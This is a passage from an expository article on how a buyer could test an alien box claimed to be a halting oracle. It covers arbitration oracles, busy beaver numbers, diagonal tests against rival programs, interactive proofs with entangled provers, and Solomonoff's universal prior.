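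A box that took its answers from this model would answer "halts". If the buyer asked for the number of steps, the box could print the digits without end, starting from the last. Further questions about the number would not help the buyer. As Kosoy noted in another discussion, the box would answer "yes" whenever the buyer asked if the number was larger than some known number. None of its answers would contradict a theorem of Peano arithmetic.

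Asking the box to give the number of digits first would not help, because if a number is larger than every ordinary number, so is its count of digits, and the box would never finish writing that count either. A computable deadline based on the program's length would also fail, because it would lead the buyer to reject genuine boxes. If the deadline left a genuine box enough time to write out every halting time, it would give a computable upper bound on those times, and the shift function has no such bound.

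Taylor accepted the objection and added a note that the original argument assumes the buyer can receive any whole number whole.

Kosoy also stated a general theorem that if a computable procedure can test a complete hypothesis, even in the limit, the hypothesis must describe a computable environment. Kelly and Schulte had proved this for streams of bits with the tree argument. "This box is a halting oracle" is a complete hypothesis because it fixes the answer to every question, so the theorem rules out any computable test of it. No series of computable tests can therefore give the buyer a degree of belief that approaches 1 if the box is a halting oracle and 0 if it is not.

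The theorem does not cover incomplete hypotheses. Kosoy's example was the claim that the box is a halting oracle in *some* model of Peano arithmetic. A buyer can refute this claim if it is false, because the box's answers would eventually contradict something the axioms prove. But the claim allows the nonstandard answers, so a box that satisfies it may still be wrong about which programs halt.

### Arbitration oracles

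Taylor then looked for an uncomputable power that a buyer could test using only answers of 0 or 1. An arbitration oracle takes any program that prints 0 or 1 if it ever stops, and always answers 0 or 1. If the program stops, the answer must match what it prints. If the program never stops, either answer is acceptable.

A box sold as an arbitration oracle can only be wrong about programs that stop, and the buyer can expose any such error by running the program. If the program prints 1 and the box answered 0, the box is not an arbitration oracle. The errors that the buyer could not expose in a claimed halting oracle were all about programs that never stop, and a claimed arbitration oracle cannot be wrong about those.

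This promise is much weaker than that of a halting oracle, so one might suspect that an ordinary program could keep it. Taylor proved that none can:

1. Suppose that a program O is an arbitration oracle. It always stops and prints 0 or 1.
2. Write a program N that produces a copy of its own text, runs O on that text, and prints 1 minus O's answer. In short, N = 1 − O(N). There is a standard method for writing programs that reproduce their own text, so this step is legitimate.
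3. Since O always answers, N always stops.
4. Since N stops, O's answer about N must match what N prints. But N prints 1 − O(N), so O(N) = 1 − O(N), which is false whether O(N) is 0 or 1.

A genuine arbitration oracle avoids the contradiction because N would have to consult the box, and the promise covers only ordinary programs.

The proof also gives a question that any particular fake would answer wrongly. If the box contains an ordinary program, the buyer could in principle build N from that program's text, and the box would be wrong about N. Running N would take little longer than the box's program takes to answer. The buyer cannot build N directly because the aliens' terms forbid opening the box, but is certain to reach the question about N by working through all possible questions.

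A box that gave random answers would soon be refuted. If it tossed a fair coin for each answer, its chance of being right about all twenty programs in a set that stop would be roughly one in a million.

Kosoy's theorem does not apply to arbitration oracles because "this box is an arbitration oracle" is an incomplete hypothesis. Infinitely many programs never stop, and every way of assigning 0s and 1s to them gives a different arbitration oracle. The tree argument works only if all the surviving records eventually agree, but they never agree about a program that does not stop. The hypothesis allows many futures, all of them uncomputable, but a program can still detect any violation of it.

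Kelly and Schulte's hypothesis that bit n is 0 whenever program n halts was also incomplete and refutable, but a computable sequence of all zeros satisfies it. No computable box can satisfy the arbitration hypothesis, so that hypothesis implies that the box is uncomputable. If the box is genuine, a learner that accepts the hypothesis until an error appears will be right from the start.

| Claim about the box | Refutable with certainty? | Could an ordinary program satisfy it? |
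|---|---|---|
| It says correctly whether each program halts | No | No |
| It also names a time, and each number arrives whole | Yes | No |
| It also names a time, and each number arrives digit by digit | No | No |
| It answers 0 for every program that halts | Yes | Yes |
| It is an arbitration oracle | Yes | No |

### The consistent guessing problem

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had described the task of an arbitration oracle before Taylor, in *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines* (2011). He called it the consistent guessing problem and gave essentially the same proof that no program can solve it.

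Aaronson used the problem to prove a theorem that J. Barkley Rosser published in 1936. The theorem applies to any formal system that is strong enough to reason about programs and whose proofs a program can list. Such a system cannot be both consistent (it never proves a contradiction) and complete (it proves or disproves every statement). Suppose one were both. To answer a question about a program M, one could search the system's proofs for one that proves or disproves that M prints 1. The search would always end, because the system is complete. If M stops, the answer would match what M prints, because the system could prove the correct answer by tracing M's steps, so also proving a wrong one would make it inconsistent. The search would therefore be a computable arbitration oracle, which cannot exist. Another reader told Aaronson that Stephen Kleene's 1967 textbook has a very similar argument.

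A halting oracle can serve as an arbitration oracle. The user asks it whether the program stops, runs the program if the answer is yes, and answers 0 if not. Aaronson asked whether the reverse was possible. Andrew Drucker, replying in the comments, offered a proof that it was not, found a gap in it, and gave a corrected proof of a stronger result. For any uncomputable sequence, there is an arbitration oracle that does not enable any program to compute that sequence. A buyer who knew only that the box was a genuine arbitration oracle would know it was uncomputable, but could not rely on it to compute the halting bits or any other uncomputable sequence chosen in advance.

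Taylor later gave another proof that arbitration is easier than halting, in *The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem* (2024). An ordinary search can identify every program that consults an arbitration oracle and would stop no matter which one it consulted, because only finitely many answers matter before it stops. Suppose a single method could turn any arbitration oracle into a halting oracle. It would translate every program that consults a halting oracle into one that consults an arbitration oracle. The original program would stop exactly when the search succeeds for the translated one, and a halting oracle can determine whether the search succeeds. But the diagonal argument shows that no halting oracle can decide in general which programs that consult a halting oracle will stop, so no such method exists.

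### The ceiling on refutable claims

Taylor went on to argue that no claim of greater power is refutable when the box gives only yes-or-no answers. The argument uses an arbitration oracle to build an imitation of the more powerful box. For a halting oracle, it goes as follows:

1. Take the axioms of Peano arithmetic, and add a symbol for the box and an axiom that the box is a halting oracle.
2. List every statement in this language. For the first one, write a program that searches through all proofs from the axioms. It prints 1 if it finds a proof of the statement and 0 if it finds a disproof, and it runs forever if there is neither.
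3. Ask the arbitration oracle about this program. If the answer is 1, adopt the statement as a new axiom. If the answer is 0, adopt its negation.
4. Do the same for each later statement, using the enlarged list of axioms. If the original list was consistent, the enlarged one always will be.
5. At some point the procedure settles the statement "the box answers 'halts' for program 17". When the buyer asks about program 17, the imitation gives that answer.

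The imitation is right about every program that halts, because tracing the program's steps gives a proof in Peano arithmetic that it halts. It may answer "halts" for a program that runs forever, but only if the axioms cannot prove that the program runs forever. A buyer who relies on Peano arithmetic can therefore never find a contradiction in the answers. The same construction works for any more powerful box that can be described in the language of arithmetic, as long as the axioms do not rule it out.

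One reader doubted that consistency with Peano arithmetic was the right standard. For reasons of simplicity, a scientist might adopt a stronger theory, or accept a weaker, probabilistic form of refutation for claims above the ceiling. The hypothesis that a box is a halting oracle might be simple and explain the data well, even if nobody could refute it. A respondent in the same discussion partly agreed, saying that a version of Solomonoff's universal prior that allows oracles would probably give "this is a halting oracle" more weight than "this is an arbitration oracle imitating one", but only by a constant factor. The respondent considered this a shift in Bayesian weight and preferred to keep it separate from logical refutation.

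A buyer who trusts a stronger theory can catch more mistakes. For example, the usual axioms of set theory prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so a buyer who trusts them can reject a box that answers "halts" for the program searching for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic. But as a comment on Taylor's 2024 proof explains, any oracle that can compute a model of Peano arithmetic can also compute a model of set theory. A seller could therefore use the same oracle to repeat the construction with the axioms of set theory, and the new imitation would pass this buyer's test too.

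Computability theorists have a version of the result that does not depend on any choice of axioms. Take any claim about a yes-or-no box that some program can refute with certainty, and that at least one possible box would satisfy. The finite records of answers that the program has not rejected form an infinite tree. A seller with an arbitration oracle can follow a path through this tree that never ends:

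- At each fork, the seller writes a program that builds both branches level by level. It prints 0 if the right branch runs out and 1 if the left branch does.
- The seller asks the arbitration oracle about this program and goes left if the answer is 0 and right if it is 1.
- If one branch is finite, the answer leads to the other. If both are infinite, the program never stops, and either direction is safe.

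The answers along this path satisfy the whole claim. So every arbitration oracle is strong enough to satisfy any refutable claim about yes-or-no answers that could be true. "This box is a halting oracle" is not such a claim, because some arbitration oracles are too weak to satisfy it.

Taylor also considered a buyer who owns a trusted arbitration oracle and uses it to test a second box. Taylor argued that this does not extend what the buyer can test, because a single hidden arbitration oracle could produce the answers of both boxes. A reader pointed out that the buyer's oracle might be independent of the second box, in which case the imitation could not control the answers of the buyer's oracle. Taylor and the reader left that case open, but the search in Taylor's later proof settles it for any test that must work with every arbitration oracle. If a box would fail the test whichever arbitration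 oracle the buyer used, an ordinary search can discover this by questioning the box, without the buyer's oracle.

### Surviving tests and gaining support

Even if a claim is refutable, the buyer still doesn't know how much a run of correct answers should count in its favour. Suppose a fake arbitration oracle runs each program for up to B steps, for some fixed B. It answers with the program's output if the program stops in that time, and with 0 otherwise. The fake is an ordinary program, and it is wrong only about programs that run for more than B steps and then print 1. The buyer can expose it only by running one of those programs for more than B steps.

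A short program can define an enormous B. Like the shift function, the largest B that programs of a given length can define has no computable upper bound, so the buyer cannot calculate how long to test to rule out even the short fakes. Kosoy made a similar point about the broader claim that a box is a halting oracle in some model of the axioms. A buyer could in principle become confident that such a box was uncomputable, but fairly simple computable rivals would remain plausible for an uncomputably long time.

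Suppose the buyer has asked about a million programs, each of which stopped within a trillion steps, and the box was right every time. Many fakes with B below a trillion would have failed by then, but a fake with B equal to a trillion would have given the same answers. The arbitration hypothesis could have failed on any of those questions but passed them all, as this fake would have. The buyer needs a reason other than these answers to prefer either explanation.

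## Checking the answers of a supposed halting oracle

A run of correct answers counts most in the box's favour when the questions are ones that the buyer can settle independently but an ordinary program would probably get wrong. Such questions are hard to find because the buyer's own methods are mostly ordinary programs too.

### Running a program and proving that it never halts

The buyer can confirm "halts" by running the program, but "never halts" needs a proof.

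The easiest proofs that a Turing machine never halts rely on repetition. If the machine returns to an earlier state with the same tape contents and head position, it will repeat the same steps forever. *Turing machines deciders, part I* (2025) describes programs that search for less obvious patterns. One of them records each time the head reaches a square farther out than any before. If two of these records on the same side have the same state and the same symbols near the head, and the matching symbols include everything the machine read in between, the machine will repeat those moves forever, each time farther along the tape.

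Another of these programs works backwards from halting. It finds the situations that could have come one step before halting, then those that could have come one step before them, and so on. For one five-state machine, number 55,897,188 in the researchers' database, no possible situation remains after three backward steps, so the machine could only have halted within its first three steps. It was still running after 10,000 steps, so it never halts.

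No collection of such methods covers every program, because, as *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) explains, programs can keep running in ever more convoluted ways. The buyer also cannot calculate how long a proof to expect, since *How to acknowledge hypercomputation?* proves that no computable function of a program's length bounds the length of the shortest proof that it halts. With such a bound, one could solve the halting problem by searching every proof up to that length for one that the program halts. Even a correct "halts" may therefore have no proof short enough to check.

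### The busy beaver numbers as an answer key

Tibor Radó introduced the shift function, which gives the longest run of any halting machine with n states, in 1962. Its values for two-symbol machines that start on a blank tape are called the busy beaver numbers. If anyone could compute the function, they could use it to check all of the supposed oracle's answers.

The busy beaver numbers for one to five states are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870 steps. An ordinary computer can simulate 47 million steps in about a second, so the buyer can check every answer the box gives about five-state machines.

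The fifth number took decades to establish because checking that a machine never halts is much harder than checking that it halts. According to the bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)*, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps in 1989. Proving that no other five-state machine halts later took until 2024, because someone had to prove that every machine still running after that many steps would never halt. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how an online collaboration settled 181,385,789 machines, with the proof assistant Coq checking every step of the proof. The result was the first new busy beaver number in over 40 years.

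General methods settled most of the machines, but a few needed individual proofs. *Skelet #17 and the fifth Busy Beaver number* (Xu, 2024) gives one for a machine that no known classification covered. Georgi Georgiev, whose nickname is Skelet, had put that machine on a list of 43 unsolved machines in 2003.

A fake box can use the same number, 47,176,870, to answer every question about five-state machines correctly. It runs each machine for that many steps and reports whether the machine has halted. Such a program exists for any number of states, since it has to store only one number. Questions about machines up to a fixed size can therefore never rule out every ordinary program, even if the buyer asks them all.

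### Six-state machines

The sixth busy beaver number is still unknown. On 30 October 2026, the bbchallenge list had 608 undecided six-state machines, or 1,303 counting equivalent machines separately. Researchers have run all of them for at least ten trillion steps.

Whether Antihydra, one of the undecided machines, halts depends on a sequence of whole numbers. The sequence starts at 8, and each later number is the previous one multiplied by 3/2 and rounded down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. Antihydra halts if the odd numbers ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. If odd and even numbers turn up about equally often, halting becomes less likely as the sequence goes on, so researchers expect Antihydra to run forever. No one has been able to prove this, and the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about a similar rule, is also unsolved.

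At one query an hour, the buyer could ask the box about all 608 machines in less than four weeks, write down the answers, and wait for mathematicians to work them out. A fake box couldn't copy the answers from a table, because nobody on Earth knows them yet. But if most of these machines never halt, a box that always answers "never halts" would also do well, so the most useful machines are the ones whose behaviour is hard to guess. The bbchallenge wiki gives one of these an estimated 3/5 chance of settling into a repeating pattern and a 2/5 chance of halting.

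Even an answer of "halts" can be impractical to check by running the machine. The longest-running six-state machine known to halt, which a contributor called mxdys found in June 2025, takes more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.1 steps. The notation 10↑↑n means a tower of n tens, each the exponent of the one below it. A tower of about eight tens gives the height of a second tower, which in turn gives the height of a third. Researchers can establish that such machines halt only by using simulators that prove general rules about a machine's behaviour and then use each rule to skip an enormous number of steps.

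For larger machines, the buyer may also have to choose which axioms to trust. The bbchallenge wiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly research digest, reports a 372-state machine that never halts, although this cannot be proved in Peano arithmetic. The same is true of a 493-state machine and a much stronger theory, the usual axioms of set theory plus an axiom about very large infinite sets. If the box answers "never halts" for one of these machines, the buyer can confirm the answer only with assumptions that go beyond the corresponding theory.

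### Why random questions are weak tests

A buyer might choose programs at random to avoid favouring the box. In some models of computation, choosing at random makes the test almost worthless. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, considered Turing machines whose tape has a left end. If the head moves left from the leftmost square, it falls off and the computation stops without reaching the halting state. They did not count this as halting.

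Their proof treats the early behaviour of a random machine as a random walk:

1. A machine with a very large number of states will probably enter a new state at each of its first k steps, for any fixed k.
2. The rules for a new state have played no part in the run so far, so the next move is equally likely to be left or right.
3. A random walk that starts at the left end of the tape eventually steps off it with probability one, by a theorem of George Pólya.
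4. For large enough k and many more states than k, almost every machine therefore falls off the tape before it halts or repeats a state.

A box that answered "never halts" to everything would be right about almost every large machine of this kind. The argument fails for a tape that is endless in both directions, because the head cannot fall off, and Hamkins and Miasnikov left that case open. They did show that some random questions are easy in every version, because about 13.5% of large machines have no instruction that leads to the halting state, and their rules therefore show that they never halt.

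A fake that ran each program for a while before answering would do better still. In *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*, Calude and Stay argue that few programs halt only after a very long run. The longer a program has run without stopping, the less likely it is to ever stop.

Random questions are harder in other programming languages. *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited* (Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen, 2015) studies optimal languages, in which the shortest program for any output is at most a fixed number of bits longer than in any other language. It proves that for every algorithm that tries to solve the halting problem in such a language, the share of programs on which the algorithm gives a wrong answer or none stays above some positive value as programs get longer.

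The proof uses the fact that the number of halting programs with at most n bits takes about n bits to describe. Suppose an algorithm failed on only one in 2ᵈ of all programs of at most n bits. Counting its "halts" answers would give the number of halting programs to within about 2ⁿ⁻ᵈ. A correction of n − d bits, plus a few bits to state d, would then give the exact number. If d were large, this description would be shorter than the minimum of about n bits, so the failure rate cannot shrink to zero.

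In an optimal language, any given fake would get many answers wrong over a long series of random questions. The buyer would still have to recognise the errors, and by the same theorem, the buyer's computable methods of checking must also fail on a fixed share of the programs.

### Questions built to defeat a named rival

The buyer can do much better by aiming at a particular suspect. Let A be any ordinary program that someone proposes as an explanation of the box's success. The diagonal argument, which shows that A cannot solve the halting problem, also supplies a question that A gets wrong:

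1. Write a program D that runs A on D's own text and then does the opposite of what A predicts.
2. Run A on D's text and note the answer. The buyer now knows what D does.
3. Ask the box about D. If the box is right, it does not contain A.

This method gives the buyer questions whose correct answer is known to be "never halts". When A answers "halts", the buyer can prove from D's text that D reaches an endless loop.

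Suppose A runs every program for a trillion steps and answers "never halts" if the program has not stopped by then. D waits for A to finish and then stops, after slightly more than a trillion steps. A therefore wrongly answers that D never halts, and the buyer can confirm the error by running D.

One question can also rule out many candidate programs at once. Suppose any of a billion programs could be producing the supposed oracle's answers. The learner can write a new program that runs all of them on its own text, then halts if the majority predict it will run forever and runs forever otherwise. If the supposed oracle is right about this new program, at least half of the candidates are wrong. The learner repeats the construction with those that remain, and 30 correct answers eliminate all billion.

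No finite number of questions can rule out every rival program, though, because some program with a stored table of answers will always match the answers given so far. The buyer can choose a new question to rule out that program, but another program with a longer table will match the new answer too.

The buyer also has to run A. If A takes a century to return an answer for D, the buyer may have to wait that long to learn the right one. A computer much faster than any on Earth could therefore be running a rival that the buyer can write down but not run.

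### Boxes that search for proofs

One such rival is a box that searches every proof in standard set theory up to some vast length L. It answers "halts" if it finds a proof that the program halts, and "never halts" otherwise. The box would pass any test in which humans checked its answers with proofs in set theory, because every proof that people can write out is shorter than L.

Without running this rival, the buyer can work out that it answers incorrectly about D. If the search found a proof that D halts, the rival would answer "halts" and D would loop, so the proof's conclusion would be false. If it found a proof that D never halts, D would halt, and that conclusion would be false too. A buyer who trusts set theory not to prove such falsehoods can infer that the search finds neither proof. The rival then gives its default answer, "never halts", which makes D halt, so the correct answer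 is "halts".

This argument assumes that set theory is trustworthy about programs, which the rival does not assume. A rival that adds this assumption to its axioms could find the same short argument and answer correctly. A rival with a much larger L could also answer correctly, by finding a proof that traces D's run to the end. The buyer can defeat each of these rivals too, but only after thinking of it.

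A physical box that tried every proof would be hard to believe in. Even a two-symbol alphabet allows more than 10³⁰⁰ strings of up to 1,000 symbols, so a believable proof-searching box would need a shortcut.

### Finney's objection and the fall of a hardness assumption

Finney suggested that the aliens had a fast method for solving every problem whose solutions are easy to check, which would give them that shortcut. Computer scientists write the claim that such a method exists as P = NP. P is the class of problems that a program can solve efficiently, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's length. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a program can check efficiently. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) explains that, because formal proofs are easy to check, P = NP would make it possible to efficiently find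 a proof of any theorem that has one of manageable length.

Finney thought P = NP was much less philosophically challenging to imagine than a true halting oracle, but added that a proof that P ≠ NP would change the situation. The P versus NP question was still open in November 2026.

Asking for the shortest round trip through a set of cities would not make a harder test. Finney wondered whether it might, since nobody can easily check that a proposed route is the shortest. But if P = NP, a program could quickly determine whether any route is shorter than a given length, and could find the shortest route by repeating this with different lengths.

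Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, and a buyer might dismiss Finney's rival for that reason. But in October 2026 a stronger belief of the same kind, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, turned out to be false. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of finding values that make a certain kind of logical formula true. Under the hypothesis, every method for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for formulas with n variables, where c is some fixed positive number. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a faster algorithm with a computer-checked proof. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another, whose core an internal Claude model found on October 16 with no human input.

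Neither algorithm comes close to Finney's fast method. The exponent in OpenAI's running time is n times (log log n)/√(log n), up to a constant factor. That fraction shrinks so slowly that, with base-2 logarithms, it is still about 0.97 for a million variables. The algorithm also gives no faster way to solve many other NP problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

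The refutation still weakens arguments from the apparent hardness of a problem. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a note from two years earlier on why people believed two related conjectures about the speed of algorithms. The note cites many people's failed attempts to find faster algorithms and the writer's own opinion. Both conjectures have since been refuted. The note gives a further reason to believe that P and NP differ: a fast algorithm for a single problem such as 3-SAT would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP. The writer found this reason more compelling but did not regard it as a proof.

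If the box succeeds at a task that people believe but have not proved to be hard, the buyer has to weigh the chance that the belief is wrong. The buyer avoids this problem by using questions built by the diagonal method, because A provably gets the question built from it wrong.

### Tests of a black box

In *How to acknowledge hypercomputation?*, Svozil and two colleagues considered a range of tests for hypercomputers. They covered both strong hypercomputers, their term for hypercomputers in the usual sense, and weak ones, which compute something computable but faster than any Turing machine could. Their general strategy was to use problems that are easy to set and check but hard to solve.

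Timing a supposed weak hypercomputer on harder and harder NP problems cannot establish that it solves them efficiently, because efficiency describes how the time grows over infinitely many problem sizes and the buyer can take only finitely many timings. The buyer would at least need to know the highest power of the problem's length at which the time could grow. Choosing the problems at random would show only the box's average performance, which Svozil and colleagues did not consider significant.

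To test a strong hypercomputer, they proposed that humans compile a set of programs, some that halt and some that do not, and keep the proofs secret. One wrong answer would show that the box was not a halting oracle. If every answer was right, and the response times were unrelated to the difficulty of the human proofs, the box would at least behave differently from a computer that searches for proofs. But this evidence would be easy to fake, since a fast computer could give every answer after the same fixed delay. The aliens' limit of one query per hour would hide any calculation that took less than an hour.

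They also considered asking the box for the opening digits of Chaitin's omega and applying statistical tests of randomness, but a good pseudorandom generator, which is an ordinary program, would pass the same tests. If the buyer used another hypercomputer to check the box, they would have to trust the checker.

### Questioning one strong prover

One of the tests that Svozil and colleagues described lets a weak checker verify an answer without seeing a proof of it. Two networks of points and lines have the same structure if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. If the box says that they do, it can prove it by giving the relabelling. If it says that they do not, the buyer can test it as follows:

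1. Toss a coin to choose one of the two networks, and keep the choice secret.
2. Relabel its points at random and show the result to the box.
3. Ask the box which network it came from.
4. Repeat with a new coin toss each time.

If the two networks differ in structure, a powerful enough box can always identify which one was relabelled. If they have the same structure, the relabelled network could have come from either, and the box can only guess. Its chance of guessing correctly 30 times in a row is about one in a billion. A halting oracle could serve as the box even though it answers only "halts" or "never halts". The buyer would ask about a program that searches for a way to relabel the first network to match the relabelled one, and halts only if it finds one.

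Computer scientists call such an exchange an interactive proof. The checker must be efficient, while the prover may have unlimited computing power. One prover can establish the answers to exactly those problems that some program can solve with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's length. This theorem is known as IP = PSPACE. One such problem is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves.

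One prover cannot go further, because a program with that much memory could explore every possible conversation with the checker, find the prover's best reply at each point, and calculate whether any prover could convince the checker. Such a program cannot solve the halting problem, so a single box cannot give an efficient checker a general way to verify the box's answers about halting.

### Two entangled provers

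A checker can learn more from two provers that cannot communicate with each other than from one. Lin (2025), in *MIP^co = coRE*, describes the exchange as a game. The checker draws a pair of questions at random, sends one to each prover, and applies a fixed rule to decide whether their answers win. The provers know the rule and can agree on a strategy beforehand.

Two provers with no quantum resources can establish the answer to any problem whose solutions a program can check in exponential time. Finney can use these problems as a test that a fast method for solving NP problems would not pass. Even if P = NP, no efficient program can solve all the problems in this larger class, so two boxes that ran only efficient programs would fail on some of them. A slower program could still pass, because these problems are all computable.

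The provers can prove much more if they share entangled particles, whose measurement results can be correlated in ways that no prior agreement could reproduce. In 2020 Ji, Natarajan, Vidick, Wright and Yuen proved the theorem MIP* = RE, which gives an efficient way to turn any program into a game. Entangled provers can win the game every time if the program halts, but if it never halts, they win with probability less than one half, whatever their strategy. Provers that falsely claimed that a program halts would therefore have less than one chance in a million of winning 20 games in a row.

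The checker's work depends on the length of the program's text, not on how long the program runs. The proof relies on compression, which turns a game that takes the checker a long time into one that takes much less, while keeping the gap between always winning and winning less than half the time. Roughly, the checker runs the program for n steps and accepts if it halts. Otherwise, the checker plays a compressed version of the same game for a much larger n. However, the amount of entanglement the provers need grows with the program's running time, and if the program never halts, no finite amount is enough.

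A buyer with two suitable boxes could therefore confirm some "halts" answers without running the program, including answers to diagonal questions about rivals that take too long to run. Success would show that the program halts, but not that the boxes are uncomputable, because ordinary computers with enough time and entanglement could also win. They could run any halting program until it stops, work out a winning strategy and control the entangled particles accordingly. The games do not certify the uncomputable part of a halting oracle's task, which is recognising the programs that never halt.

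The guarantee also depends on physics. The provers must be unable to communicate during the game or predict the checker's questions. The checker could prevent communication by placing them far apart and demanding answers before light could travel between them, which assumes that no signal is faster than light. Quantum theory must be right about how strongly separated systems can be correlated. A buyer who is not allowed to open the boxes would have to rely on these assumptions to rule out cheating.

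### Certifying "never halts"

The last of these assumptions depends on which mathematical model of entanglement is correct. In the tensor product model, which is the usual one, each prover measures only its own quantum system. In the more general commuting-operator model, both provers measure a single system, and the only requirement is that the order of their measurements makes no difference. The two models agree for finite systems but can differ for infinite ones.

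Lin proved that the commuting-operator model reverses the result. In this model, an efficient procedure turns any program into a game. If the program never halts, the provers can win with probability one, or as close to it as they like. If it halts, their chance of winning is less than one half. An efficient checker could thus verify "never halts" without a proof, but could no longer verify "halts" in this way for every program.

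For some programs that never halt, provers with ordinary equipment, meaning any finite quantum system, cannot win the corresponding game more than half the time. A program can search through the strategies that use finite quantum systems and calculate how often each one wins. If every program that never halts had such a strategy that won more than half the time, this search would eventually identify all of those programs. Simply running programs identifies the ones that halt, so the two procedures together would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

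Suppose two boxes could win these games for every program that never halts, without communicating. The buyer could then decide whether a program halts, with a very small chance of error, by running it and playing the game repeatedly until either the program stopped or the boxes had built up a long series of wins. No ordinary program could do this, so the boxes and the buyer would together form a hypercomputer. In practice, the buyer could try only finitely many programs. Boxes with a hidden radio link could also imitate the wins, since boxes that know both questions can usually find answers that satisfy the rule.

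Nobody knows whether nature allows commuting-operator strategies that finite systems cannot approximate. Provers can win a certain game with probability one in the commuting-operator model but less than half the time in the tensor product model, so an experiment could in principle look for the difference. Lin notes that the game's sets of questions and answers have around 10²⁰ members, which makes the experiment impractical, and suspects that the games from the new proof are about as large. Lin also proved that no algorithm can determine in general whether a given game separates the two models.

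## How much weight the data carry in a Bayesian comparison

When several explanations are consistent with the box's answers, a Bayesian learner can still compare them. It first gives each explanation a prior probability. After each answer, it multiplies each explanation's probability by the probability that the explanation assigned to that answer, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If two explanations both predicted every answer with certainty, the odds between them remain the prior odds. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a general way to set those prior odds.

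### Solomonoff's universal prior

Imagine feeding a universal Turing machine an endless series of coin tosses as its program. The universal prior of a record x, written M(x), is the probability that the machine's output begins with x. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, give this formula, where the sum runs over every minimal program p whose output begins with x:

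M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p)

A program is minimal if removing bits from its end would stop it from printing x. The coin tosses have a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of spelling out any particular 100-bit program, and each extra bit halves the chance, so short programs count most. The probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x followed by 1) divided by M(x). The probabilities of 0 and 1 can add up to less than 1, because some programs print x and then nothing more.

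Up to a constant factor, M is also a weighted average of all the forecasters that a program can compute, or at least approximate from below. A forecaster's weight is 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of its shortest program. An uncomputable hypothesis has no such program, so its weight is zero, as Rathmanner and Hutter note.

The main argument for the prior is a bound on its losses. A forecaster's loss on a bit is −log₂ of the probability it gave to that bit. A forecast of one half costs one bit, whichever way the stream goes, and a correct forecast made with probability 0.99 costs about 0.0145 bits. The losses on a whole record add up to −log₂ of the probability that the forecaster gave to the record. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, derives the bound in two steps:

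1. Suppose M includes a forecaster μ with weight w. Then M(x) is at least w times μ(x), because the other forecasters can only add to the sum.
2. Taking −log₂ of both sides, the total loss of M is at most the total loss of μ plus log₂(1/w).

For example, if μ has weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, M never falls more than 1,000 bits behind it, however long the record grows. The proof doesn't depend on what produced the record, so the bound also holds on uncomputable streams.

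When the stream comes from a program, M learns to predict it. For a 1,000-bit program, Rathmanner and Hutter's bound implies that the probabilities M gives to the correct next bits fall short of 1 by at most about 693 in total over the infinite stream, so the shortfalls must shrink to zero.

No program can compute these forecasts. A program can approximate M(x) from below by running more and more programs and adding the weight of each one that prints x. But a forecast is a ratio of two such quantities, and improving the approximations may raise or lower the ratio. The estimates converge to the right forecast, but nobody can calculate how close they are at any stage.

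### A prior of zero

No number of correct answers from the aliens' box can raise the probability that it is a halting oracle, because M gives that hypothesis zero weight. Dai considered replacing the ordinary machines in Solomonoff's definition with machines that have access to an oracle. The new prior could give the aliens' claim positive weight, but it would give zero probability to a device that solves the halting problem for the new machines. The same problem would recur for a prior based on still stronger machines.

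Dai had earlier proposed going past all of these levels with a prior based on definitions in set theory. An object's weight would depend on the length of its shortest description in a formal language, even if no machine could follow that description. This prior gives positive weight to a halting oracle, whose behaviour can be defined in a sentence. But it gives zero to a device that decides whether any statement of set theory is true, because the language of set theory cannot define truth for its own statements. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* makes the same argument about second-order logic, which also allows general statements about sets of objects. It says that we would give a small but positive probability to an alien's claim to have such a device.

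The same page also gives a shorter argument, based on Berry's paradox. For any probability distribution P, there is a smallest whole number to which P gives a probability below some extremely small limit. This description of the number is short, so a prior that favoured everything with a short description would have to give the number a higher probability than P does. Therefore, no P can be such a prior.

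A defender of Solomonoff can answer that the phrase defines a number without giving a program that prints it. To find the number from the phrase, a program would have to compute P, the universal prior, which no program can do. The paradox therefore rules out a prior that favours all short definitions, but not one that favours all short programs. The defender must then justify leaving out definitions that don't give programs, including the definition of a halting oracle.

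### Hypotheses as methods of prediction

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, replying to Dai (2009) in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, argued that Solomonoff's method is meant to beat every computable way of assigning probabilities to what happens, and does not assume that the universe is computable. A person who reasons about uncomputable objects by a computable method is using one of the forecasters already in the method's mixture.

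Sterkenburg compares a similar defence to Hans Reichenbach's attempt to justify induction. Reichenbach accepted that no method is certain to succeed, and tried to show that induction succeeds if any method can. The loss bound gives a version of this guarantee, but it limits only the total extra loss. Sterkenburg notes that M need not converge to correct forecasts on every stream where some other forecaster does.

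To apply the defence to the aliens' box, suppose that scientists check each of its answers some time after receiving it. One forecaster assigns probability 0.5 to each check agreeing with the box, and another assigns 0.99. If the second forecaster's program is 1,000 bits longer, it starts with far less weight, but each agreement nearly doubles its weight relative to the first. The two weights become equal after about 1,015 agreements. At one query an hour, that many queries would take six weeks, although checking the answers might take much longer.

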